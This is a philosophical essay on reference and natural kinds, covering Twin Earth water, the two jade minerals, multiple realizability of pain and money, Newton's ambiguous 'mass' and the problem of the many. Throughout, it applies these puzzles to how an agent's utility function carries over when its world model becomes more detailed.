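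Paul Needham, a philosopher of chemistry, has defended a macroscopic test instead. Two samples are different substances if mixing them at the same temperature and pressure raises the entropy. This test separates heavy water from ordinary water, but it faces the same difficulty as the example of the two kinds of argon, where the entropy of mixing depended on which pistons the experimenter had.

Putnam conceded part of this in 1975, when he wrote that two liquids are the same if they agree in important physical properties, and that importance depends on our interests. He later moved away from Kripke's view that substances have essences. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this left him without any single, general notion of "same substance", which he needed to support his own verdict about Twin Earth.

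Weisberg's *Water is not H2O* (2006) questions the assumption that the ordinary kind water corresponds to a chemical kind containing all molecules with the formula H₂O. Putnam's approach depends on this match, because without it chemists couldn't analyse samples to discover what the ordinary word applies to.

### How well the proportion of H₂O predicts usage

Allowing for impurities by counting any liquid with enough H₂O as water does not save the structural rule, whatever the cut-off. Seawater is about 96.5 percent H₂O and a cup of plain tea is more than 99 percent, so any minimum that admits seawater also admits tea.

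Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, ran four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test whether people's beliefs about a liquid's composition predict whether they call it water. On average, the students judged tea to be 91 percent H₂O and salt water only 83 percent, although they would normally call only the salt water "water". Neither the presence of H₂O nor its proportion predicted the use of the word well. A liquid's use, location and source also seemed to matter. But Malt found signs of a second, stricter sense of "water" that applies only to H₂O.

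*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work in Italian with laypeople and chemists. Each group of 22 or 23 people estimated the percentage of H₂O in either 47 liquids called water or 47 other liquids, such as juices. The ranges in the table run from the lowest average estimate for any liquid to the highest.

| | Liquids called water: average (range) | Other liquids: average (range) |
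|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% (46–82%) | 51% (26–82%) |
| Chemists | 96% (85–99.5%) | 68% (6–96%) |

The ranges overlap in both groups, so even the chemists' estimates allow no clean cut-off. Examples of water seemed more typical the more central they were to human life, with a correlation of 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists. Estimated H₂O content did not correlate significantly with typicality in either group, though adding it to centrality slightly improved the prediction of typicality for chemists. Chemists were also more willing than laypeople to say that familiar kinds of water are "only partly water".

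The laypeople's estimates are far too low, since most of the liquids called water are almost entirely H₂O. Their errors don't count against Putnam, because on his theory whether something is water depends on its actual composition, not on what people believe about it. The comparison of tea and seawater is stronger evidence against him because it uses actual compositions. Barbara Abbott replies that tea is water, and that we call it tea because the more specific name is more informative. An agent that accepted her reply and valued the total amount of water would be indifferent if someone turned its reservoir into tea.

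### Jade

The word "jade" covers two minerals. Jadeite, NaAlSi₂O₆, is a sodium aluminium silicate in the pyroxene group. Nephrite, Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂, is a calcium magnesium iron silicate in the amphibole group. Jadeite is a little harder and denser, but both are tough and take a fine polish. A traditional test for jade is that an ordinary penknife won't scratch it, but the Penn Museum points out that this test doesn't distinguish jadeite from nephrite.

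In 1975, Putnam used jade as an example of a word that applies to two different structures. Jaegwon Kim later used the same example in a debate about higher-level kinds. Putnam said that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, just as there are two kinds of jade. On this view, XYZ fails to be water only if it turns up after samples of H₂O have fixed the word's reference.

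Joseph LaPorte argued in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that even then the answer isn't fixed. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years and called it *yù*. Jadeite from Burma began to reach them in quantity in the late eighteenth century. According to LaPorte, they could tell it was a different stone but came to count it as *yù*, and nothing in their earlier usage required them to accept or reject it. If he is right, the carvers decided that jadeite was *yù* rather than discovering it, and the crew of Putnam's spaceship could equally well have decided that XYZ was water.

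Later work on the history of jade makes LaPorte's example weaker evidence for a deliberate decision. Liu, Hughes and colleagues report in *Broken Bangle* that the Burmese stone already had its own Chinese name, *fei cui*, before European mineralogists called it jadeite. Buyers who had a separate name for the stone didn't have to decide at once whether it was *yù*. A broad sense of *yù* did develop, since Chinese mineralogists now call jadeite "hard *yù*" and nephrite "soft *yù*", but this doesn't show that traders made the decision when the stone arrived.

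The European history is better evidence that samples alone can leave the answer open. The American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by any other name* traces the word to a stone that sixteenth-century Mesoamericans wore as a remedy for colic. The Spanish called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", and a misprint in a French translation produced "jade". By the mid-seventeenth century the American supply had stopped, and Europeans had transferred the name to the stone used in carvings arriving from China.

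The French chemist Damour analysed nephrite in 1846 and found that it was an amphibole. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many Chinese carvings reached Europe. Hughes recounts that Damour then found that the intensely green stones had a different composition, and named them jadeite in 1863. Citing Hacking's *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007), Hughes notes that the original Mesoamerican stone had also been jadeite. The implications of the structural rule therefore depend on which samples fixed the meaning of "jade".

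| Samples that fix the reference of "jade" | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Mesoamerican stones of the sixteenth century | Not jade | Jade |
| Chinese carvings made before Burmese jadeite arrived | Jade | Not jade |
| Chinese carvings in Europe after 1860 | Jade | Jade |

Each row is a possible reading of "jade", and an agent that valued jade would want different stones under each. If we count all the later groundings along with the first samples, we get the third row. But a speaker in 1800, who had different groundings, could have reached a different answer by the same method.

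Some new stones do not raise the problem. Barnes reports that nephrite from British Columbia came into use as jade in China in the late nineteenth century. It was the same mineral as the traditional stone, so the structural and role rules both classify it as jade.

The choice can recur at a finer level. Lotus Gemology, which publishes *Broken Bangle*, says that the gem sold as jadeite is a rock made of three pyroxene minerals, jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor. "Jadeite" could therefore refer to the rock, whose samples don't share a single mineral structure, or to the mineral, in which case some stones that dealers sell as jadeite are mostly something else.

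### Experiments on structure and role

Putnam and Kripke relied on their own judgments about cases like Twin Earth. Several groups have since asked ordinary speakers, with conflicting results.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some of them read about a substance or animal on Twin Earth that seemed exactly like gold, a tiger or water but had a different inner structure. They could answer that it was a member of the kind, that it was not, or that in one sense it was but in another sense it ultimately was not.

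| | In one sense yes, in another no | Member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the participants in the water case gave Putnam's answer. When the liquid also looked different from water, 81 percent said it wasn't water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the mixed answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 4.73 for the statement that the thing belonged to the kind in a sense, and 4.39 for the statement that in a sense it truly didn't. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

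Context also affected people's judgments. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants about a university that had to supply water for a science test, and others about a town that restricted home pools of water, with similar stories for gold and tigers. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth version as a member of the kind when they read about a rule like the town's. The same pattern appeared with genetically modified salmon, among both 150 online participants and 193 graduate students, most of them at elite universities. The effects were small. Context accounted for roughly 4 to 7 percent of the variation in the ratings.

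Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argued in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that the meaning of a kind term shifts with the conversation. One of their examples is the catoblepas, a monster described in old natural histories, probably from sightings of wildebeest. People tended to deny that catoblepas exist but to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest. The first answer makes sense if the word refers to whatever fits the description, and the second if it refers to the animals that prompted the description.

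By contrast, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) gave 600 participants stories about new samples that looked like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure. The experiment used three types of question, and the results did not confirm the two-sense view's predictions but fitted the view that underlying structure is the only criterion. The wording may explain part of the conflict, because Tobia and colleagues explicitly offered their participants the two-sense answer. They acknowledge that this answer might also attract people who regard the case as borderline, as one might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in one sense and not in another.

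*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) supports an intermediate position. In three experiments, people's judgments depended on both appearance and underlying structure, and varied by degree with a new sample's similarity to standard ones. A graded judgment doesn't define an ordinary coarse-graining map. The agent would have to choose a threshold, or give XYZ a partial weight like the one de Blanc's program gave to the middle of the corridor.

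Answers also vary between groups. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study in which Indian and Indonesian participants gave less weight than Americans to hidden structure in a water case. More educated participants gave it more weight than less educated ones.

Surveys like these can't directly refute the Kripke–Putnam theory. Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that, on this theory, facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what the speaker's words refer to. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* recommends testing how people use a word instead of asking for their intuitions about what it refers to. But the disagreement itself matters to an agent that has to interpret human values, because even a full survey of the people concerned might not yield a single map.

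### What past usage settles

Past usage excludes many maps. A map on which tap water isn't water is wrong on any of these theories, apart from the occasional mistaken sample. So is a map that excludes samples differing from tap water only in ways nobody would consider relevant, such as coming from a different tap.

Corrections are more informative than the original classifications. A prospector who calls a nugget gold, then retracts the label when an assay shows it is pyrite, was not using "gold" for anything that looks like gold. The correction favours the structural rule over a rule based on appearance. It is weaker evidence against the role rule in general, because pyrite also fails to do much of what gold does; for example, it is brittle and can't be hammered into leaf. Separating the structural rule from the role rule requires a substance that passes every ordinary test but differs in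 structure, and people seldom encounter one before the science that reveals the difference.

A dealer who used the penknife test would reject soft imitations, which shows that looking like jade wasn't enough for a stone to count as jade. But jadeite and nephrite both pass the test, so even years of such corrections would not settle which mineral the word "jade" referred to. One could say that the old word partially denoted each mineral, but this only describes the ambiguity.

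In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. An agent's reasons for valuing water can guide it in the same way. If it wants people to have something safe to drink, and XYZ is safe, it should accept XYZ and refuse to fill the taps with heavy water, even if heavy water counts as water and XYZ does not. If it values water for no further reason, its past usage does not settle how it should treat either liquid.

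## Multiple realizability and disjunctive kinds

The word "jade" came to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, by accident, so mineralogists could separate them without losing much. Many philosophers think that categories such as pain and money also cover physically different things, but that these things share a function. Metal, paper and shells can all be money, because what makes something money is what people can do with it. An agent that valued such a category and then learned about the physical differences would have to decide whether it had valued the function or the particular things that serve it.

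A kind is *multiply realizable* if physically different kinds of thing, called its *realizers*, can play the role that defines it. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes "multiple" as variability in the mechanism and materials from which something can be made.

A kind is multiply realized only if its instances play its role in different ways. A spring trap and a glue trap catch mice by different mechanisms, so they are two realizers of "mousetrap". Two spring traps that differ only in colour are not, because colour plays no part in catching the mouse. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 are more like the two spring traps, since the extra neutron hardly affects the bonds an atom forms. A coarse-graining map can therefore put several microstates in one cell without the corresponding kind being multiply realized.

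### Putnam's octopus and Fodor's money

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam used this idea to argue against the theory that pain is a physical state of the brain.

1. If the theory is true, every organism in pain is in that physical state, and no organism that can't feel pain could be in it.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, so the state must be possible in all their brains, different as they are.
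3. The state must also occur in any extraterrestrial that feels pain.
4. The theory makes the same claim about every psychological state. If even hunger has a different physical basis in mammals and octopuses, the theory is false.

Putnam granted that such a state might exist. Octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes independently, so the same physical basis for pain might also have evolved more than once, but he thought this very unlikely. A defender of the theory could count "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single state, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc without saying what was wrong with it.

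In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued against an account of how the special sciences (those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology) reduce to physics. On that account, economics reduces to physics only if each of its kinds matches a physical kind, meaning a property that appears in the laws of physics.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains more valuable metal, people keep that one and spend the other. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description that covered them all would be a long *disjunction*, a list of alternatives joined by "or", and it would also have to cover every monetary system that people could ever invent. Fodor thought that if this description matched a physical kind, it would be an accident on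 a cosmic scale.

He also argued that joining two laws with "or" doesn't produce a third. Sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and friction causes heat. It follows that whenever either cause occurs, one of the two effects occurs, but nobody would call this a law of nature.

Economists could avoid disjunctions by recognizing a separate kind of money for each material. Fodor objects that they would then have no general statement of Gresham's law, only a list of what happens in each system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives a similar example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. An American sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict that the next digit will be 1 because we know what the person wants. We could not predict this from a description of the person's muscle movements so far. People can also learn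 the emergency number, notice an accident and dial in countless physically different ways.

### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that pain is multiply realizable but draws the opposite conclusion about psychology.

1. A law must be *projectible*, which means that observed cases that fit it should raise our confidence about the next case.
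2. "Jade is green" is not projectible. Suppose we check our records and find that every green sample was jadeite. The samples support "jadeite is green" but tell us nothing about nephrite. (Plenty of real jade is white or brown, but this doesn't affect the argument.)
3. According to functionalists, to be in pain is to have some property with certain typical causes and effects. If the only such properties are Nₕ in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians, then to be in pain is to have Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ.
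4. Psychological regularities hold because of physical mechanisms. If sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired.
5. Martians have different wiring, so evidence about human pain doesn't show that pain makes Martians anxious.
6. Pain is therefore no better suited to scientific laws than jade is. There can be a science of human pain and a science of Martian pain, but no unified science of pain.

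Kim supports the second step by showing what would go wrong if we could confirm claims about any disjunction we liked. Observing black ravens supports the claim that all ravens are black. Each black raven also fits the claim that everything that is a raven or a swan is black. If the ravens confirmed that claim as well, they would confirm that all swans are black.

Kim objects to kinds that join dissimilar things, whether or not the word for them contains an "or". This is his reply to the objection that every kind is a disjunction under some description. Emeralds, for example, are African emeralds or non-African emeralds, but Kim considers this harmless because the two groups are similar in the ways that matter.

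Kim also argues from causal powers. A particular pain has exactly the powers of its physical realizer, since otherwise it would have powers that physics couldn't account for. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, so pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. *Emergence Unscathed* rejects this conclusion. One weakness of Kim's argument is that things can differ in many of their powers but share those that a science studies. Banknotes burn and silver coins don't, but both can buy bread. Fodor had already made a similar point in 1974, when he wrote that any two things, however different physically, share indefinitely many properties.

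Kim's alternative is *local reduction*, which identifies pain with Nₕ in humans and with Nₘ in Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this approach to David Lewis, who compared it to a lottery, where "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" can both be true if they refer to different weeks.

Even a species may be too broad for such an identification, because brains differ between people and change with injury and learning. Kim thinks neuroscientists have good reason to expect people's brains to be similar enough. If they are not, he would accept reductions for narrower groups, or even a separate one for each person.

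Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, agrees that there could be no single science of human, ape, Martian and robot psychology if psychological terms named multiply realized functional properties. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, denies that multiple realizability has refuted the claim that physics can explain whatever the special sciences explain.

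### Functional kinds and lists of realizers

Fodor answered Kim in a second paper, *Special sciences* (1997). He argues that pain differs from jade because jade is just jadeite or nephrite, while the list of possible realizers of pain is open-ended. In his view, pains are united by their role, and whether there are laws about things with that role is a fact about the world that philosophers can't settle by noticing that the realizers differ.

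Leaving the list open-ended doesn't help by itself. Kim had already said his argument works for an infinite list, and adding untested realizers gives us no reason to expect them to resemble the tested ones. Fodor's appeal to the role is more promising, because some consequences follow from a role no matter what fills it. People who know about silver coins can predict that Gresham's law will also hold for gold coins and paper notes of the same face value. The prediction depends on people being free to choose which money to spend and preferring to keep whichever is worth more.

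Temperature is an example from physics. In a gas it depends on the motion of the molecules, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that even a vacuum can have a temperature, because of the radiation in it. Heat flows from hot to cold in either case. If one joule passes from something at 400 kelvin to something at 300 kelvin, the entropy of the first falls by 1/400 J/K and the entropy of the second rises by 1/300 J/K, so the total rises by about 0.0008 J/K. This calculation doesn't depend on what either thing is made of.

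Kim's argument therefore proves too much if it excludes every multiply realized kind from scientific laws. It is more convincing for consequences that don't follow from the role that defines the kind. For example, knowing that something is at 300 kelvin doesn't tell us whether it conducts electricity. If the role of pain includes causing anxiety, Martians in pain are prone to anxiety by definition. Otherwise, to know whether they are, we need to study Martians or find a general reason why anything with that role would cause anxiety.

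Fodor found it puzzling that so many regularities hold across different physical mechanisms, and asked why there is anything except physics. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, distinguishes two readings of Fodor's position. On the first, the special sciences are independent of physics only because of limits on what we can know, while on the second, their laws are independent in reality. Loewer thinks the second reading answers Fodor's question in a sense but is immensely implausible. The examples of money and temperature don't depend on the second reading, because we can explain why their laws hold for different realizers.

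### Corkscrews and rewired ferrets

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one are not different realizers, because both metals contribute the same thing, rigidity. A waiter's corkscrew, with a single lever, and a winged corkscrew, with two geared levers, are better candidates for different realizers.

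Shapiro poses a dilemma about what such realizers have in common. If they work in the same way, there is only one realizer, and the kind reduces to it. If they work in different ways, we may be unable to say much about both of them except that they remove corks, which is just what we meant by "corkscrew". A science of such kinds would therefore either not be independent of physics or have no empirical laws.

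Money and temperature suggest a middle position between the two options. Gresham's law follows from how people use money but is not part of the definition of money. Temperature is a harder case, because gases and radiation share a physical quantity, the rate at which their entropy changes with energy. Shapiro could say that this quantity is temperature's only real realizer. According to Rosenberg (2001), Shapiro holds that a functional state is reducible when its realizers share a causal feature that makes them play the role.

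In *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences*, Rosenberg objects that Shapiro overlooked the main source of multiple realization in nature, natural selection. Selection favours whatever has useful effects, regardless of its structure, so it can give different animals different mechanisms for the same job.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro use stricter criteria, counting two things as different realizers of a kind only if they meet four conditions.

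1. One science or classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make the second classification separate them are among those that make the first put them together.
4. These differences are more than the variation that the first classification already recognizes among members of the kind.

Red and blue corkscrews fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. The fourth condition excludes, for example, two corkscrews that differ only in that one has a slightly longer lever and needs slightly less force.

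Polger and Shapiro apply these criteria to experiments on ferrets by Mriganka Sur and his colleagues. Sur's team surgically redirected nerve fibres from one eye in newborn ferrets so that their signals reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. As adults, the ferrets treated signals arriving by this route as light, not sound. Two different brain regions therefore seem to do the same job.

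They argue that it isn't. The rewired region had developed much of the organization of normal visual cortex, so it seems to have processed the signals in a similar way. The remaining differences in organization went with a difference in performance, since the ferrets saw less sharply through the rewired region. An anatomist would call the region auditory cortex because of its location, but the location doesn't explain how it processes visual signals.

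This is good evidence that brain plasticity need not produce multiple realization, but it concerns one function in one species. Octopuses might still realize pain differently from mammals. An agent also has to consider realizers that nobody has made yet, because it may be able to make them.

### Valuing a role or a realizer

Pärnpuu treats multiple realizability as one of three kinds of change in granularity. He considers it harder than cases where bridge laws identify each old category with a new one, but easier than cases where the two theories share no concepts. His example is two people who suffer the same burn but have different brain activity. He thinks an agent should recognize that both are in pain, and suggests looking for similarities in their behaviour and injuries, though he warns that behaviour can mislead. He also notes that an agent may not know it has the problem. For example,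 if it knows only one combination of genes that produces blue eyes, it has no reason to look for others.

Pärnpuu says that bridge laws no longer work when a category is multiply realized, but translating a utility function doesn't require laws that run in both directions. A coarse-graining map has to classify a microstate containing Nₕ as a state of pain, but this doesn't require every pain to contain Nₕ. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar defence of reduction by Robert Richardson, who argued that sufficient conditions are enough. A long list of realizers is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but it is difficult to decide whether a new realizer belongs on the list and whether everything on it has the same value.

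Suppose an agent's coarse model contains people who are sometimes in pain, and the agent assigns a utility of −1 for each person in pain. Nₕ realizes pain in everyone the agent has encountered. A surgeon offers to replace the cells that realize a patient's pain with electronic parts. The parts would respond to injury as the cells did and have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the patient would go on groaning and asking for relief. The alternative is a drug that ends the pain but has side effects worth −0.4.

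The agent could interpret its old utility function as penalizing whatever plays the role of pain, penalizing Nₕ alone, or penalizing each realizer by a separate amount. In the last case, suppose it counts electronic pain as 0.3 times as bad as human pain.

| | Values the role | Values one realizer (Nₕ) | Values each realizer separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Replace the cells | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
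| Give the drug | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Best option | Drug | Replacement | Replacement |

The three interpretations agree about every pain the agent knew of before. If the agent values the role, the operation achieves nothing, but if it values only Nₕ, the operation is a complete cure. If it values each realizer separately, it prefers the drug when the weight for electronic pain exceeds 0.4.

The patient would say that it still hurts, but this can't settle the matter because the electronic parts would produce those words whichever interpretation is right. Someone who thinks that pain is essentially a feeling would want to know whether it really hurts. Kim observes that people with this view would reject reduction even if pain had the same physical basis in every species.

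Kim's argument against a science of pain doesn't show that the agent should value each realizer separately. He compares pain to tables, which exist and are useful although there are no scientific laws about them. An agent can likewise value a category that has no scientific laws. However, his point about jade applies to evidence about value.

Suppose the agent is unsure which pains matter and can ask its designers. It gives a probability of r to the hypothesis that value depends on the role, in which case either all realizers matter or none do. Otherwise, each realizer matters or not independently of the rest. Under both hypotheses, any given realizer has a 1/2 chance of mattering. The designers then say that human pain matters. The probability that electronic pain matters becomes

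r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = (1 + r)/2.

If r is 0, the probability that electronic pain matters is still 1/2, so the agent has learned nothing about electronic pain. If r is 0.6, the probability is 0.8. Asking about a thousand more humans would not raise it, because both hypotheses predict the same answers. Only a question about a different realizer can distinguish them. If the designers say that electronic pain matters too, r rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the probability that a third realizer matters rises from 0.8 to 0.875. If they say that it doesn't matter, the role hypothesis is false.

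Fodor's defence of functional kinds can't supply the missing evidence. Gresham's law extends to new kinds of money because it follows from how people use money. Similarly, the agent may be able to predict from pain's functional role that an octopus will avoid whatever injured it. But the agent can infer from that role whether the octopus's pain is as bad as a human's only if the role is what the agent cares about.

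An agent that does care about the role must still decide what belongs to it. Suppose a Martian withdraws from injuries and remembers to avoid them, but never becomes anxious or distressed. The Martian is in pain if the role includes only avoidance, but not if it also includes distress. Avoidance and distress go together in humans, so the agent's experience with humans fits either definition.

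## Several equally good candidates for one old term or object

The Martian and the electronic parts were new to the agent, but an old term can also be ambiguous about things the agent has dealt with all along. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) argues that Newton's word "mass" is an example, because relativity contains two quantities that each have some of the properties Newton attributed to mass.

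### Newton's mass

The two quantities are

- rest mass: m = √(E² − p²c²) / c²
- relativistic mass: M = E / c² = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where E is a body's total energy, p its momentum, v its speed and c the speed of light. They are equal when the body is at rest. At 0.6c, √(1 − 0.36) is 0.8, so M is 1.25 times m. At the Moon's orbital speed of about one kilometre per second they differ by only 6 parts in a trillion, so nobody in Newton's time could have noticed that there were two.

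Each quantity makes some central claims of Newtonian physics true and others false.

| Newtonian claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum equals mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body has the same mass at every speed | True | False |
| The masses of separate bodies add up to the mass of the whole system | False | True |

The third claim fails for rest mass because a system's rest mass includes the energy of its moving parts. If two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, fly apart at 0.6c in opposite directions, the pair has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. Rest mass also doesn't perfectly fit the second row's idea of constancy. In Newtonian physics, a body's mass changes only if it gains or loses a part, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy*. But heating a kilogram of water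 from 20°C to 100°C adds about 4 nanograms to its rest mass.

Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity Newton's word "mass" stood for. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "mass" partially referring to both quantities, and Field calls it *partial denotation*. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Jupiter has more mass than the Moon" is true. "Momentum equals mass times velocity" and "a body has the same mass at every speed" are each neither true nor false. Joining those two claims with "and" produces a false sentence, because no single reading makes both true.

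In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field adds an example from before Newton. Nobody then distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" could have meant either "more massive than" or "weighing more than". A 100-kilogram rock on the Moon is more massive than a 50-kilogram rock on Earth but weighs a third as much. Field says there is no fact about whether the rock on the Moon is heavier in the old sense. He thinks future physicists may find similar ambiguities in our terms.

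Suppose an agent with a Newtonian coarse model wants to maximize the total mass of its gold bars, and then learns relativity. Accelerating a bar to 0.6c increases its relativistic mass by 25 percent but leaves its rest mass unchanged, so whether this serves the agent's goal depends on which of the two it takes "mass" to mean. If it chooses relativistic mass, it must also choose a frame of reference, since speed is relative. An agent that measured speeds relative to itself could increase the mass of all the gold it left behind by flying away from it.

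Some indeterminacy of this kind has no consequences. Field borrows an example from Robert Brandom, in which an isolated community invents complex numbers and writes the two square roots of −1 as / and \\. Nothing determines which of them is our i. But exchanging i and −i throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so the choice doesn't matter to anyone who cares only about the truth of such sentences.

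### Attempts to find a single referent

One objection is that, in modern physics, only one of the two quantities counts as mass. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that the use of relativistic mass has declined and that its opponents call rest mass "mass", which is also standard in particle physics. *On Relativistic Mass* (Petkov) quotes a letter in which Einstein recommended speaking only of rest mass, because relativistic mass had no clear definition.

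This is weak evidence about Newton. Brown describes the dispute as being about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners, which can't show what an earlier physicist was referring to. The rejected quantity also remains in physics, because it is energy divided by c².

A defender of rest mass could also make the first row of the table true by reinterpreting "velocity" as the distance a body covers per second on its own clock, which is 0.75c for a body moving at 0.6c. Momentum does equal rest mass times this quantity. The first two claims are then both true, but "velocity" now has two candidates of its own, so an agent has to translate such terms together instead of one at a time.

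Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, gives a different argument that "mass" has a stable reference. He compares finding a word's referent to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and a bag weighs 52 grams, we infer that it contains 10 coins, since there are no fractional coins. Similarly, an imperfect theory can still refer to a real property if no other property nearby fits better. Norton thinks "mass" in both theories refers to the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration.

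He is arguing against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who held that Einstein changed what "mass" refers to. His argument is less effective against Field, because relativity does supply two candidates. Resistance to acceleration doesn't decide between them, because at 0.6c a body resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25m, but a push along its direction of motion as if its mass were 1.95m. In Norton's analogy, Newton's "mass" is more like a bag that weighs 52.5 grams.

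In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that definitions in scientific theories are imprecise but argues that this does not normally make reference indeterminate. "Mass" could still be an exception.

Some philosophers hold that every vague word has an exact but undiscoverable meaning. On their view, Newton's word stood for one quantity or the other, although we could never find out which. Field finds this incredible. He contrasts it with questions about the interior of a black hole, where there is a fact of the matter even if we can never discover it. If there is a hidden fact about Newton's word, an agent choosing between the two readings can reasonably assign a probability to each. If Field is right, the agent has nothing to be uncertain about, and a weight of 1/2 on each reading would be a compromise, like the weights de Blanc's program gave to the middle of the corridor.

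### The problem of the many

A single object can have far more candidates than a term like "mass". *The problem of the many* (Unger, 1980) drew attention to this, and *Many, but almost one* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1993) illustrates it with a cloud. The cloud consists of droplets that gradually thin out, though from the ground its edge looks sharp. Many collections of droplets, each with a slightly different boundary, are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If all of them are clouds, there are many clouds, and if none is, there is no cloud, although we thought there was exactly one.

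Lewis's other example, from Peter Geach, is a shedding cat named Tibbles. It is unclear whether her loose hairs are parts of her, and the same is true of atoms at a cat's surface. If a cat has 20 such atoms, and each may be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates for being the cat. If the fine model describes atoms and the coarse model describes cats, each candidate corresponds to a different coarse-graining map.

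Suppose an agent's utility is the number of cats, and it counts every candidate as a cat. One cat with 20 doubtful atoms would then count as 2^20, or 1,048,576, cats. A second such cat would double the total, but so would loosening one more atom on the first cat until it was also doubtful. Loosening two atoms would quadruple the total, so the agent would gain more utility by making its cat shed than by breeding cats.

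Predictive fit gives the agent a reason not to count each candidate as a separate cat. Its coarse model predicts that two cats eat about twice as much as one, but the million candidates together eat only one cat's dinner. A map on which there is no cat on the mat also fails, because something is eating the food. The coarse model therefore supports a count of one, but it gives no basis for choosing which candidate is the cat, because they all eat and purr alike.

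The problem barely affects a utility function that depends on a total quantity. A 4-kilogram cat contains roughly 4 × 10²⁶ atoms, so if the agent values the total amount of cat and counts each atom only once, the 20 doubtful atoms change the total by 5 parts in 10²⁶. Two options keep the same order under every map if their totals differ by more than the number of doubtful atoms they contain. The diamond-making agent's utility function is of this kind, because it counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, regardless of where one diamond ends and the next begins. But an ambiguity can still matter if it affects a large part of the total, as the gold moving at 0.6c showed.

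### One cat, many or none

Unger's own solution was to deny that clouds and cats exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, he accepted that the argument applies to most ordinary kinds of thing, including people, and that we may be unable to name or point to any of them. Most philosophers take these consequences as a reason to reject his view. An agent that adopted his view would get zero utility from cats whatever it did, so its old goal would no longer guide it.

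Another response is that one of the candidates is privileged. Ned Markosian holds that only some collections of particles make up an object, and that there is no explanation of which ones do. This gives the right count, but Terence Horgan objects that a good theory shouldn't contain a huge number of separate, unexplained facts about composition. Lewis acknowledges that his natural properties don't single out a candidate either, because a cat's edge is gradual and no particular boundary is more natural than the others.

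E. J. Lowe instead distinguishes the cat from the lumps of matter that make it up, so none of the lumps is a cat. Lewis replies that each lump has the size, weight and movements of a cat, and even purrs. If that makes each lump a cat, there are 1,002 cats instead of 1,001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lowe answers that being a cat may depend on a thing's history or surroundings, so a lump can be just like a cat at a given moment without being one.

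Lewis offers two solutions of his own. The first accepts that all the candidates are cats but counts them by *near-identity*, treating cats that overlap almost completely as one. People sometimes count this way in everyday life. If two roads merge for a short stretch, a walker who crosses there crosses both but would say he crossed one road.

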